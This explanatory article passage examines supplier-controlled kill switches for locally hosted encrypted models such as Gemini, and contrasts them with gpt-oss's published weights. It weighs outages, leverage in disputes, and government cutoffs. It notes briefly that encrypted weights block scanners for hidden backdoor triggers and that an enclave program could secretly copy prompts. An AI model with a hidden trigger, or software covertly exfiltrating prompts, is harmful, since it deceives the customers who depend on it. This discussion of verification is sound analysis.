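A supplier's ability to refuse to unlock a model adds ways for the customer's copy to stop working. A bank running gpt-oss on its own server depends on electricity and working hardware, while a bank running the connected version of Gemini also depends on its internet provider, Google and Intel. In its documentation, Google tells customers to contact their Google representative if attestation fails. A supplier could also go out of business or discontinue the product, leaving the customer with an encrypted file that nobody would unlock.

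A fault in a supplier's key server, or an attacker who broke into it, could shut down every copy due to renew its permission, which could affect many customers at once. By contrast, an operator who makes a mistake with a private copy of gpt-oss affects only that copy.

A supplier could also use the switch to pressure a customer in a dispute over prices or permitted uses. Anthropic had no such power over the Pentagon's copy of Claude, but a supplier has it if its model needs renewed permission to keep running. A government could order the supplier to cut off a foreign customer.

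This matters for one group Cirrascale hopes to attract, countries whose laws don't allow data to leave and where Google has no data centre. Driggers told VentureBeat that private copies of Gemini would suit them. A connected machine might satisfy such a law, but an American company could still stop the machine. A foreign government worried about this has good reason to choose the air-gapped version. Google named Singapore's Home Team Science & Technology Agency among the early users of that version, according to SiliconANGLE.

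Encryption also makes the model harder to examine. Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers needs access to the weights, and so do most newer detection methods. A customer who can only send prompts to a locked model has to rely on tests of its behaviour, or trust the supplier.

The customer also has to trust the enclave program, which decrypts and handles the customer's prompts, because whoever builds the program could include a function that copies them. Red Hat argues that attestation should be mutual, so that the customer as well as the supplier can verify what is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that checksums don't help a customer who doesn't know what the program does. They propose letting the customer read the source code and build the program from it. If the customer's build is identical to the supplier's, the supplier hasn't secretly added anything.

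A contract can reduce some of these drawbacks. The supplier could accept a longer time limit, promise notice before refusing a renewal, or leave a key with an independent company in case the supplier went out of business. Each of these protects the customer by making the supplier's off switch slower or less certain to work. The customer could also keep an open-weight model as a backup, which would protect it against any refusal but might give worse answers.

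Some customers will accept the switch because their alternatives are worse. Google would be unlikely to put Gemini's weights on a bank's server without this protection, so the bank would otherwise have to send its data to Google or use a model with published weights. The case for a switch is strongest when a model could do serious harm, since the supplier could stop a customer who misused it. But the supplier would first have to find out about the misuse, and the enclave that protects the weights can also hide the customer's prompts from the supplier.

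### Why this can't lock published weights

None of this gives OpenAI any control over gpt-oss. The lock works only because the customer never has the weights in readable form, and OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights unencrypted.

A developer could write a runtime that refused to load a model without permission, but the operator could use llama.cpp or vLLM instead. An operator might run gpt-oss inside an enclave, for example to hide its prompts from the cloud company that owns the machine. In that case the operator decides which software to approve, and OpenAI has no key to withhold.
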